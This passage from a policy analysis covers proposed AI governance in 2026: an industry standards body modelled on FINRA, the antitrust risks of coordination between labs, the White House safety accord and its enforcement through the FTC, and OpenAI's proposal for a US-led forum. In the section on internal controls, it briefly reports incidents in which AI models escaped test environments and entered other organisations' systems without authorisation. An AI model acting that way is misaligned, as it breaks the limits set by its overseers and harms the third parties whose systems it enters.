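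The industry pays for FINRA and helps to write its rules, but a public authority makes membership compulsory, checks the rules and hears appeals. A body that copied only the industry funding and rule-writing would have far less power over a company that disagreed with it.

### From a draft executive order to SAFA

For a time the White House seemed likely to provide that authority. Three days after Hassabis published his essay, Bloomberg reported that officials were reviewing a proposal based on FINRA and developed with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's involvement, according to Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy of the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank. Officials drafted an executive order, but it stalled. In *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information, 李 links this to public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the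 chipmaker Nvidia. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, says that the draft did not win enough support inside the administration, though both explanations may be true.

The White House then reportedly told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government got more involved. On 15 September OpenAI confirmed that the three were working on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). On 24 September, five days before the White House accord, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported the body's tentative name and the hope of launching it by the end of the year or early in 2027. Most of what the public knows about SAFA comes from this report, which relied on unnamed people familiar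 with the plan.

According to 李, SAFA would support outside testing of models before deployment, write rules for how developers report safety and security incidents, and certify independent auditors. It would also spell out what companies must do to keep their existing voluntary commitments. This last task could be the most useful, because companies have taken advantage of vague wording in the Seoul pledge and in their own frameworks. If SAFA defined what it means to assess a risk "as appropriate", outsiders could tell whether a company had done so.

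The working group had not decided whether SAFA should test models itself. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) already tests some, but members of the group doubted that it had enough resources for the most complex models. They had not agreed how the two bodies would divide the work or who could join SAFA. They did not expect Meta and many developers of open models to be evaluated in the first round, though SAFA's standards might apply to them later if their models became capable enough.

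Possible leaders included Sriram Krishnan, a former AI adviser in the Trump White House, and Arati Prabhakar, who directed science policy under President Biden. Beth Barnes, the founder of METR, was a candidate for scientific adviser. Some of these people had not yet been approached. Having leaders from both administrations could help SAFA survive a change of government.

As of early December 2026, SAFA does not appear to have launched. The table compares the plan reported in September with its models.

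| | FINRA | Hassabis's proposal | SAFA as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership | Compulsory for nearly all firms that deal with the public | Voluntary review, then a compulsory test for the US market | Undecided |
| Approval of rules | SEC | Federal oversight, in a form still to be settled | No government role |
| Checks | FINRA inspects its members | The body tests models, partly with federal agencies | Support for outside testing; own testing undecided |
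| Penalties | Fines, suspension, expulsion | Exclusion from the US market in the second stage | None announced |
| Appeals | SEC, then federal court | Not specified | None announced |

SAFA would therefore begin without the three things that give FINRA control over firms: members who cannot leave, a regulator that approves the rules, and the power to fine. It could still expel a member or publish a failed audit, which would hurt a company whose customers or insurers asked for certification but would have little effect on a developer that had never joined.

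State law might give SAFA's standards some legal force even without federal action. California's SB 53 requires a large developer to explain how its safety framework incorporates industry-consensus best practices. If a company wrote a SAFA standard into its framework as a firm commitment, California could fine it for ignoring that standard, at least until the company revised the framework.

### Why rivals risk breaking antitrust law

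Three of the largest companies in a market cannot simply agree how to run it. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. According to Holland & Knight, courts treat some agreements, such as price fixing and limits on output, as illegal per se, meaning regardless of their effects. They judge other agreements under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

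Courts could treat a promise by rival labs to slow down as a limit on output, and a good motive would probably not make it legal. The National Society of Professional Engineers once banned its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap engineering would be dangerous. The Supreme Court rejected this defence in 1978 because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. A lab that defended a pact by saying that competition makes AI unsafe would be making much the same argument.

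The antitrust risk therefore depends heavily on how the companies word an agreement. Holland & Knight contrasts labs that jointly decide to slow down with labs that jointly fund safety research while each sets its own timetable. The second arrangement is much less risky. Common test methods and incident-reporting rules also carry less risk than a pact on pace, because members can still compete on how fast they develop. Existing law protects joint research ventures only partially, according to Holland & Knight. Private parties can also sue under antitrust law and recover three times their losses, so an administration could not remove the risk by promising not to prosecute.

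FINRA's federal supervision also helps with antitrust law. In 1975 the Supreme Court held that antitrust law did not apply to the New York Stock Exchange's fixed commission rates, because Congress had put them under the SEC's supervision. A body with no government role could not make that argument. When the executive order stalled, the labs lost a possible antitrust defense as well as an enforcer.

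### The waiver in Amodei's September essay

Amodei raised the antitrust problem on 12 September in "We Must Pace the Frontier", an essay that calls for slower progress in AI capabilities so that safety work can catch up. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* describes the essay's plan. Each frontier developer would give outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access to check whether it followed its stated practices. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

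Anthropic committed to the evaluators immediately, which a company can do without consulting its rivals. Agreeing on limits is harder. One version would use checkpoints, so that if a model could, for instance, break into software at a certain success rate, it would have to meet agreed alignment standards before its developer continued. The labs might also limit the computing power they use for training or the use of AI to improve AI. Amodei wrote that the government would "need to issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Miller (2026) writes in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that the waiver would allow competing labs to discuss joint limits on pace.

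Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two federal antitrust enforcers, responded within days. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* reports that he said "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time. He said the two together would protect established companies from challengers. He was giving a personal opinion, did not name Anthropic and said the president would set AI policy. But the administration does not seem to have been much more receptive. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption covering a coordinated slowdown, much more than Amodei's narrow waiver for conversations.

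OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google for several weeks and saw no need for a waiver to talk about safety. When asked why he did not get the other lab leaders in a room to make a plan, Altman replied, "I think that will happen" (Oreskovic, 2026, *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies*). Several antitrust experts also thought that existing law allowed some coordination against catastrophic risks, and pointed to earlier official guidance that lets companies share cybersecurity information.

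Lehane and Amodei can both be right, because they were talking about different things. The labs probably need no waiver to write a common format for incident reports, but they would take a serious risk by agreeing to delay their next models by six months. SAFA's reported tasks are all of the safer kind, which may be one reason the plan moved ahead while a joint slowdown met resistance. Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump also rejected a slowdown outright.

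### Would SAFA entrench its founders?

Ferguson's suspicion has a long history in economics. A rule that costs every company the same amount hurts the smallest ones most, so a large company may gain from a rule it also has to obey. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) applies this to the evaluators, arguing that Anthropic accepts a burden voluntarily and then asks the state to impose it on competitors. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the Canadian developer Cohere, wrote that "a small group of commercially aligned companies" should not write the rules behind an antitrust waiver.

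Outside checks can be expensive. According to The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, Anthropic has hired the consultancy Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years. Few start-ups could pay close to that. The magazine also questions the evaluators' independence and alleges financial and family connections between Anthropic and METR's funders. METR says it takes no money from AI companies. SAFA would certify auditors, so its founding companies would have some influence over who was qualified to inspect them.

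Private standards bodies have misused this sort of influence before. In a case that reached the Supreme Court in 1982, an executive of a leading maker of boiler safety devices sat on a committee of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers. He helped draft a letter from the society implying that a new competitor's device was unsafe. The Court held the society liable under antitrust law. SAFA would decide which models count as frontier models and what they must pass, so its committee members would face similar temptations.

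Hassabis responds that models below the frontier, including those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt. The thresholds would rise with the technology, so a company some way behind the leaders might never reach them, and any company that did would gain prestige as a frontier lab. The exemption addresses much of the argument about costs, since a developer that can afford to train a frontier model can probably afford to have it tested. It helps less with a challenger that is just catching up, because the rules would start to apply just as it became a serious competitor.

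Open models are a harder case. Hassabis expects developers to help fix critical vulnerabilities after release, but a developer cannot recall copies of a model's weights once it has published them. A standard that assumed developers could recall every copy would exclude open models, even if it didn't mention them. His proposal gives open-source developers board seats, but nobody has said whether SAFA will do the same.

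Amodei can point out that Anthropic has accepted burdens before its rivals had to. The company says it has delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. His latest proposals also oppose broad preemption, in which a federal law would override state ones, according to thezvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. A company that only wanted convenient rules would probably prefer one federal law to a growing number of state ones. Some of the plan's most powerful opponents are also not small challengers. Zuckerberg, for example, rejects industry-wide coordination and wants each company to take responsibility for its own products, as ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reports.

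This doesn't show what the founders intend, but the safeguards matter more than their motives. A small brokerage that thinks a FINRA rule favours large firms can object to the SEC before the rule takes effect, and can appeal if FINRA punishes it. Under SAFA's current plans, a small AI developer would have no comparable protection. Government oversight would therefore reduce the risk of entrenchment, as well as making the rules easier to enforce. Other critics worry that SAFA would be too weak to entrench anybody. Bill Gates said in September that self-regulation was not enough for AI, and one person involved with the Frontier Model Forum told The Information that new organisations are sometimes just a way to respond to public concern.

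### How the standards could reach other countries

Hassabis hopes that the American body will become a starting point for shared international standards. The compulsory stage of his plan would affect foreign companies directly, because a French or Korean developer would have to pass the test to sell a frontier model in the United States. The developer would probably sell the same tested model elsewhere, so customers in other countries would benefit even if their governments had done nothing. SAFA does not control access to the American market, so it cannot impose such a requirement without the government's backing.

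Other regulators could also accept SAFA's work as evidence under their own laws. Aviation authorities already do this when they rely on each other's inspections of aircraft designs. In the EU, a developer that has not signed the Code of Practice could submit SAFA test results to show that it complies with the AI Act. The AI Office would not have to accept them, and it would have good reason to refuse if the developer's industry controlled the tester. Legislators could copy SAFA's definitions into statutes, much as California built on the companies' safety frameworks.

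Governments may hesitate to adopt standards they had no part in writing. TechCentral, a South African publication, notes that Hassabis's plan gives African governments no say in the body that would decide which models reach their markets. Its board would draw on industry, the US government and the open-source community. The plan also wouldn't stop the US government from using export controls again, so a country could adopt the American standards in full and still lose access to a model overnight. OpenAI tries to address this worry in its separate proposal for a US-led forum, which would offer members access to AI. Hassabis's plan also doesn't explain how an American body would get Chinese developers to submit their models.

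Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, compares the idea with the Financial Action Task Force, which sets international rules against money laundering, and the Basel Committee, which sets international capital rules for banks. He argues that they worked because ignoring them carried real penalties, and that a voluntary standard is only a suggestion. The members of those two bodies are mostly governments, central banks and regulators, which can put the rules into effect at home, whereas SAFA's founders are three American companies.

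## The White House accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, while Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were still working out the details of SAFA, they joined Meta, Nvidia, xAI and President Trump in signing a page of safety promises at the White House, titled the White House Accord on Super Intelligence: Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. "Super intelligence" here just means AI; Trump ordered federal agencies to switch to that term the same day. The accord contains no penalties, so its force depends largely on whether companies can be punished under existing law for breaking public promises.

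### Who wrote it and who signed

Mark Zuckerberg, Dario Amodei, Elon Musk and Jensen Huang signed for the companies they run, Sundar Pichai signed for Google, and Greg Brockman signed for OpenAI as its president. All six companies are American. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists several executives who attended but did not sign, including Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Amazon's founder Jeff Bezos and Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD. Microsoft and Amazon had signed the EU's Code of Practice, which is much stricter, so the accord's requirements probably did not deter them.

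Zuckerberg appears to have written the first draft. Gold (2026), in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge*, traces the idea to a conversation between Zuckerberg and Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, at a state dinner for China's president the week before. The two men discussed concerns about AI regulation, according to NDTV's *How State Dinner Chat Led To Big Tech's New AI Pact With Trump* (2026). Zuckerberg then talked to Huang about principles the main companies could accept, and sent a draft to other executives before the lunch. Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, reports that Politico confirmed the account with five people familiar with the meeting. Two of them said Huang and administration officials helped shape the text. Meta declined to comment, and all the sources are anonymous, but two news organisations reached the same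 conclusion.

The text fits Zuckerberg's opposition to industry-wide coordination. It opens with the principle that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". It sets no capability thresholds and contains no promise to pause. Less than three weeks before signing it, Amodei had called for joint limits on the pace of development, which the text does not include. Zuckerberg and Huang, who had opposed the stalled draft order, thus shaped the text the president signed.

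### What the four layers require

The first layer is internal controls. A company monitors what its models can do, and whether they behave as intended, during training and after deployment. The text lists cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and says models must not hack or access systems "in unintended ways". That wording followed a summer of such incidents. Infosecurity Magazine counts four cases in which Anthropic's models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without authorisation.

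An internal team then checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems. The third layer is an independent external auditor or evaluator, who makes the same checks. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company acts on them. Large banks manage risk in a similar way.

The auditor assesses whether a company's controls "are operating as intended", according to the accord's text, which The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes at length. Because the company decides what its controls are intended to do, an auditor could approve a lab whose controls were weak, as long as they worked as designed. The four layers also don't require anyone to publish the audit or send it to the government.

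Lawyers have also criticised the accord's verbs. A former official of the US committee that reviews foreign investment for security risks, writing in Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, objects that the signatories only "believe" each company "should" adopt the four layers. By law, the committee's own agreements with companies must be effective, verifiable and enforceable, and a government lawyer would strike out both words because nobody can show that a company has broken them. The official finds "will" only in the promise to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. But the official overlooks the accord's closing sentence, in which the signatories make a vague promise that "each of our companies are committed to doing this", whether or not the law requires it.

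The promised meetings could eventually settle questions that the four layers leave open, such as what counts as an adequate control. The promise doesn't include a date for the first meeting or specify whether outsiders may attend. The companies might use SAFA for these meetings, although only three of the six signatories are planning SAFA.

### The dates agreed in December

The accord originally had no deadlines. On 3 December the six companies met the administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, and agreed on some. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force. SpaceX took part in place of its subsidiary xAI. The White House published the results that evening (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

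| Promise | Date | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Roadmap and timeline by 31 December 2026; minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 | What the minimum must contain |
| Internal checking team | Formed by 31 December 2026 | Its size and powers |
| External auditor | Hired by 31 December 2026 | When the audit must finish and who may read it |
| Board committee | Aim to meet and review compliance by 31 January 2027 | What happens if it does not meet |
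| Meetings on common standards | None | When they start and what they must produce |
| Codification | None | Whether it happens at all |

The board review is the least firm of the dated items. In the White House statement, which The Standard reproduces from Reuters, each company commits only to "aim" to have its committee meet by the end of January. None of the promises carries a penalty, and companies have no deadline for fixing problems that an auditor finds.

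AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*, a newsletter article written before the December meeting, argues that every signatory already had all four layers. If so, the companies will meet most of the deadlines with little change. The dates are still useful because an outsider can check on 1 January whether a company has named an auditor, which nobody could have done in October.

### Can the FTC enforce a moral promise?

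When a reporter asked whether the agreement was binding, Trump answered, "I think it's morally binding", according to Common Dreams' *'As Dangerous As It Is Absurd'* (2026). In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) argues that it has more legal force than that, because the Federal Trade Commission can punish a lab for breaking a public promise.

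The argument rests on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices. The FTC has often used it where no specific safety law existed. *“Reasonable” cybersecurity in forty-seven cases* (Messieh, 2024) counts 47 actions against companies over unfair or deceptive cybersecurity practices. According to Mondaq's *What The Platform Says. What The Platform Does*, the agency compares what a company tells its users with what its software and staff do.

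To prove deception, the FTC would have to show that a representation, omission or practice is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably and is material to the consumer's decision (Mondaq, *The FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement Concerning The Suppression Of Accuracy*, 2026). The accord meets some parts of this test better than others.

It was hard to find a representation in the companies' September statements, because they mostly said what they believed each company should do. A promise to hire an external auditor by 31 December is a much clearer representation, but a missed deadline would still make a weak case. Although the FTC does not have to prove that a company intended to deceive, the company could reply that it had made the promise honestly and was still looking for an auditor. The case would be far stronger if a company told customers in February that an independent auditor was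 checking its models when none was.

Few people who use a chatbot will have read the accord, which makes it harder to argue that such a claim could mislead a reasonable consumer. But its signatories wrote that the four layers would give customers and the public confidence in the technology, so they can hardly argue that they were not addressing customers. Whether the claim is material depends on the buyer. A student probably doesn't choose a chatbot because the company behind it has a board committee, while a hospital or a bank might well ask about outside audits before it signs a contract. The FTC's 1983 policy statement on deception makes materiality easier to show, because it presumes that express claims are material.

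An FTC win would not usually bring an immediate fine. For a first deception under Section 5 alone, the FTC generally obtains an order and can seek penalties only if the company later violates it. Such orders can require a company to change its operations and report to the agency for years. An order could therefore legally require one lab to undergo an audit that had been voluntary.

The FTC under Trump could still bring this kind of case. Holland & Knight's *A Look At The FTC's Current Approach To AI Regulation* finds that the agency has cut back enforcement over what AI products can do but still pursues false statements about them. Ferguson, its chairman, also seems more comfortable with deception cases than with unfairness cases. In 2024, as a commissioner, he opposed penalising Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake reviews. Zweifel-Keegan's *The FTC says your company's agents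 are your problem* recalls that he argued that unfairness requires proof of substantial injury that people could not avoid, and that a developer should not be held responsible for other people's misuse of a general tool. These arguments would not protect a lab that lied about its own audits.

The FTC is already investigating several AI companies for potentially unfair or deceptive practices, according to *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Baker Botts. AI Central reports that the investigation covers how the companies contained their agents and what they disclosed about incidents. The investigation may give the FTC the documents it would need to enforce the accord's promises, but it began before the accord, so it isn't evidence that the FTC will enforce them.

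Politics could still discourage the FTC from acting. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* points out that when Trump was asked how the government would deal with misuse, he named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA but not the FTC. Ferguson is a vice chair of the task force and attended the December meeting, so he knows what the companies promised. But to act, he would have to accuse them of breaking an arrangement his own administration had presented as a success.

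Deception law also applies only to companies that make claims. Microsoft and Amazon made no promises in the accord, so they cannot break it. If the FTC punished a signatory, other companies might decide it is safer not to sign. California's SB 53 depends less on the accord because it bans frontier developers from making any materially false statement about how they manage catastrophic risk.

### The June order and the next Congress

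Trump had tried another voluntary arrangement before the accord. In June 2026 he signed an executive order calling for a framework under which developers would give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement. Yet the government imposed the export controls on Anthropic's models that same month, and OpenAI later limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at its request. In October, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, an article in the legal publication Lawfare, described the result as licensing in practice. By early November the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information.

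None of this is in the accord's four layers. Londono notes that the accord leaves the government's role unclear. A company could complete all four layers and still not know whether the government would let it release a model. The public cannot tell what officials look for either, because neither the companies' audits nor the government's reviews have to be published.

The administration has preferred such arrangements to legislation. Trump opposes a new federal law, and Johnson said after the lunch that technological advances had "rendered obsolete" the proposals of an earlier House task force on AI. The White House (2026) did propose a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence, but Congress had not enacted it by July. *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* (Moriarty, 2026) recounts that Trump's December 2025 order on state AI laws asked for a federal framework that would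 override any that conflicted with it. Writing such arrangements into federal law could therefore remove existing duties as well as add new ones.

Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November midterms and take control in January 2027. Many of them want more than the accord. Senator Elizabeth Warren called self-regulation "a recipe for disaster", and Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC under President Biden, asked Congress to act, in ABC News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026). The law firm WilmerHale, in its November analysis *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas. Transformer, an AI policy publication, judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that strong legislation had become much more likely. Trump would still have to sign it, or two-thirds of each house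 would have to vote to override his veto.

A bill built on the four layers may have the best chance of passing, because Trump and the largest developers have already signed on to them. It would also bind Microsoft and Amazon, and it would require the outside audit and the board committee, which California's and New York's laws do not. But if Congress codified only the accord and overrode the states, the public would lose the published frameworks and incident reports that state law already requires, and it might never see the audit. Democrats would presumably ask for penalties and incident reporting in return for a single national law, and it isn't clear that Trump would accept them.

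AI Central suspects that the aim was always to turn the accord into law, because the signatories would have written rules that they already met and their smaller rivals did not. Congress could spare small companies most of the cost of complying by copying California's revenue threshold.

### Could another government join or copy it?

Zuckerberg described the accord as one that "the whole industry could come to", but its text has no international clause and no procedure for joining. It is not a treaty, so other states cannot accede to it. Trump stressed that he had "signed it as president", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump, tech moguls, release AI deal following White House luncheon*, but he did not commit the US government to anything that another leader could match. If a British or Japanese prime minister endorsed the text, the companies' obligations would not change.

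Such an endorsement would also bring a foreign government very little. If the controls make a model safer, its users abroad benefit with or without it. Their governments lack information and influence, but the accord would not have required OpenAI to tell Australia about the Medicare breach any sooner, and it does not include foreign regulators in the meetings on common standards.

It makes more sense for other governments to copy the accord than to join it. Nothing in the four layers depends on American law, so another government could ask the developers operating in its territory to sign a similar page. It could then add what the original lacks, such as prompt notice of incidents and a summary of each audit for its own AI safety institute. Governments that did this together could accept the same audit, so a company would not need a separate one for each country. The December deadlines would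 also be worth copying, since they made the promises easier to check.

Some governments may be able to enforce the promises without signing anything. Under the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, a company that tells consumers it follows a code of conduct and then breaks it can be found to have misled them, if the broken commitment was firm and verifiable. A European court would first have to accept that the accord is a code of conduct. Then the promise to hire an auditor by 31 December would probably qualify, but the "aim" of holding a board meeting by the end of January probably would not.

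## OpenAI's proposal for a US-led forum that offers access to AI

The White House accord gives other governments almost no reason to join. Three months earlier, in a Financial Times article on 1 July 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had proposed a US-led forum that would give them one. Its members would follow common safety rules and in return get dependable access to the most capable models.

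### From the G7 lunch to the article

OpenAI had wanted some kind of international body for years. Its *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) called for something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an authority that could inspect AI systems, require audits and restrict deployment. Companies would first voluntarily adopt parts of what such an agency might one day require, and individual countries would follow. In July 2024 Altman called instead for a US-led coalition to keep authoritarian governments from taking the lead in AI, Fortune (2024) reported. At the New Delhi summit in February 2026 he was again asking for "something like an IAEA", according to Outlook India's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026).

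On 17 June, Altman took the idea to the G7 leaders' meeting in Évian, France. Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models* describes a lunch at which he was the first executive to speak. Amodei, Hassabis, Alexandr Wang of Meta, President Trump and the leaders of France, Britain and Germany also attended. Chris Lehane of OpenAI told reporters afterwards that the countries and companies in the room were "coalescing" around a forum in which democratic countries could work on standards. He hoped the standards would help secure "ongoing and continued access to the frontier models". Much of this account comes from OpenAI, and others at the lunch may have been less enthusiastic.

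The article, published two weeks later, gave more detail about the plan. In its Arabic edition, *هكذا يمكن أن نجعل الذكاء الاصطناعي آمناً للجميع*, Altman (2026) says the forum should set accepted safety standards, publish impartial analysis of models' capabilities and dangers, and make the technology available to countries and companies that take part and follow the rules. Government representatives and independent technical experts would sit on it. A country would become a member by committing to the rules, and companies in that country would undergo regular audits and certification to get reliable access to advanced systems. The audits would apparently cover businesses that use frontier models, whereas the Seoul pledge and the American state laws apply to developers.

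Altman also wants the forum to govern the labs and protect them from commercial pressure to race. He warns that if the world fails to agree on standards, the only option will be harsh restrictions, perhaps imposed by each country separately. The article leaves out how members would vote and who would decide whether a country had broken the rules.

### Why access might persuade governments

As with the White House accord, safer models would benefit people abroad whether or not their government had joined, so safety alone gives a country little reason to accept the rules or pay for audits. Sellers can refuse access to AI, however, which makes it what economists call a club good, a benefit that a group can keep from outsiders. Altman's plan uses access to reward governments for adopting safety rules.

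Businesses in most countries can already buy access to American models, so the forum's offer of access would attract members only if non-members got less. The labs would have to stop selling their best models to non-members, or at least sell them later or in a weaker form. A lab that did this alone would lose those customers to its rivals, and if the labs agreed to do it together, they would risk breaking antitrust law. The US government would probably have to impose the restrictions through export controls.

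### The choice for a country without a frontier developer

Suppose the forum invites Chile, whose banks, hospitals and ministries have no domestic frontier model to turn to. The government has three main options.

| Option | What Chile gets | What it costs | Who can cut it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Join the forum | Frontier models and shared analysis of risks | Accepting rules written mostly elsewhere; audits of Chilean companies | The forum, and Washington separately |
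| Stay out and buy from American labs | Frontier models for as long as the labs may sell them | The subscription price | The labs or Washington |
| Download a Chinese model | A model some months behind the frontier | Computers, staff and its own safety tests | Nobody, for copies it already has |

Unless the forum's rules forbid Chinese models, Chile can join and keep a downloaded one as a backup, which is probably the sensible policy. But the backup weakens the forum, because if Chile were expelled, it would lose only the difference between the frontier model and the downloaded one. That difference is small for a chatbot that answers questions about tax forms, but being a few months behind could matter a great deal when Chile is trying to find flaws in its power grid's software before an attacker with a newer model does.

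The forum could try to increase its leverage by banning members from using Chinese models. Countries would then have to give up more to join, and some might stay out. Those countries would run models that the forum had never tested, on computers it could not inspect. Chinese developers could also stop publishing new versions, so Chile's backup would slowly become outdated.

### The export controls of June 2026

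On 12 June, five days before the lunch in Évian, US export controls restricted foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026). Anthropic suspended both models entirely to comply, Fortune (2026) reported. Access did not return until 1 July, the day Altman's article appeared. The order showed the guests at Évian how quickly they could lose access, even if, like France and Britain, they had done nothing to cause it.

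Membership in Altman's forum would not have kept the models available, because the Commerce Department acted under US law, which a political commitment to other governments cannot override. For the promise of access to be meaningful, the US government would have to limit its power to issue such orders, for example by exempting members in good standing or guaranteeing them notice and a hearing. Altman does not propose such limits in his article.

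Officials then had OpenAI limit GPT-5.6 because they judged that it had similar capabilities. Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, by a former White House staffer who notes that the piece does not represent OpenAI's views, argued that nobody, including the administration, knew what a lab had to do to win approval. According to the piece, the administration would therefore refuse every request for a general release until it had a standard. The US, then, had no standard at the time to offer members of the forum it was proposed to lead.

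The episode is also a good argument for the forum. A foreign hospital that relies on a frontier model would be better off if officials judged the model by published tests rather than negotiating privately with its developer. OpenAI's *Keeping America out in front on AI* acknowledges that leading on international standards requires "a strong national foundation".

### Bargaining power and OpenAI's interest

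*O plano de Sam Altman para “tornar a IA segura para todos”*, ECO's Portuguese report on the article, points out that Altman wants the benefits of AI to reach everyone but gives Washington the central role in deciding how. A member that depends on American models has little leverage to oppose a rule that the United States wants.

Some countries have more to bargain with. The Netherlands is home to the only company that makes the machines needed to print the most advanced chips, and South Korea is a leading producer of the memory that AI processors use. The EU can restrict a lab's access to a very large market. These governments would get better terms by negotiating together before the forum exists than by joining one at a time afterwards. They would gain more from a vote on new rules and a right to appeal to an independent body if they lose access than from a seat at an annual meeting.

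OpenAI has an obvious commercial interest in the proposal, since the reward for complying would be a product it sells. A single set of rules would also spare it from dealing with different ones in every market. In September, while preparing to sell shares to the public, the company warned in Mint's *OpenAI seeks US-led framework for global frontier AI standards* that the alternative to US leadership was a "fragmented, uneven, and conflict-ridden system".

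But OpenAI would lose sales in countries that stayed out, and the forum might restrain OpenAI's own development. The company has also asked Congress for mandatory safety requirements, including independent assessments and incident reporting, according to The Star's *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026). Altman's own article says that citizens and their elected representatives should write the laws. If governments accept that principle, they should write the terms of membership themselves. Analysts writing for the Brookings Institution, a US think tank, similarly argued that the G7 should accept the industry's help with standards only if the resulting agreement was enforceable, SiliconANGLE reports.

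Besides the models, the United States can contribute classified intelligence, secure computing facilities and expertise in chemical, biological and nuclear defence, all of which OpenAI listed in a June blueprint. Few other governments could test as well whether a model helps with biological weapons. Access to the test results might be the most valuable part of the forum for a country in Chile's position, and the United States could share them without withholding anything from anyone.

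### Aviation and nuclear energy as models

Altman cites civil aviation, financial rules and the IAEA as evidence that countries can govern a powerful technology together. In aviation, access gives countries a reason to comply. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, sets minimum standards that its member states put into their own laws. A country can refuse to recognise the certificates of foreign aircraft and crews that fall below those standards, so a government that neglects the standards may leave its airlines unable to fly abroad.

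But Chile can refuse American aircraft just as the United States can refuse Chilean ones. Almost every country has airspace and airports that others want to use, so even small states have something to trade. In Altman's forum, the most valuable access would go one way, from a few American companies to everyone else.

The IAEA is closer to what Altman has in mind. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons accept the agency's inspections, and the treaty promises them access to peaceful nuclear technology. Altman points out that the IAEA began early in the Cold War, but its founding members included the Soviet Union. Altman would start with the G7, and Lehane spoke only of democratic countries. A forum without China could not stop Chinese developers from supplying the countries it excluded.

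Inspection is harder too. As SiliconANGLE notes, inspectors can physically examine aircraft and enrichment plants, but labs train their models in data centres, where outsiders can see little of the work. In 2023, OpenAI suggested tracking computing power and energy use, which might reveal a large training run but would show little about how the finished model behaves. But a lab can close a customer's account in minutes, whereas a country that has bought a reactor keeps it. Altman's forum would thus find it easier to punish a member than to check whether the labs were following the rules.

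At the lunch in Évian, the Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, reportedly compared the forum with the Financial Stability Board, which he once chaired. The G20 countries set up the board after the 2008 financial crisis to coordinate their financial regulators. Its recommendations are not legally binding, and members put them into effect at home. Unlike the proposed forum, the board does not offer members a product in return for taking part.

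### The lab employees' petition

Common standards might make each lab more careful without slowing the industry down. In "Pacing the Frontier", a statement published in July, lab employees asked Washington to support international tools for slowing the industry. The statement had 1,224 signatures when thezvi discussed it in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. It had more than 1,300 by 4 August, according to *Gottheimer Supports "Pacing the Frontier" Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (2026), a press release from the office of Josh Gottheimer, a congressman who backed it.

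The employees worried that AI systems would do more and more of the research used to build new AI systems, and that progress would then become too fast for anyone to understand or control the results. They asked for the ability to slow down if necessary, not for a pause. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed the statement, and both companies endorsed it.

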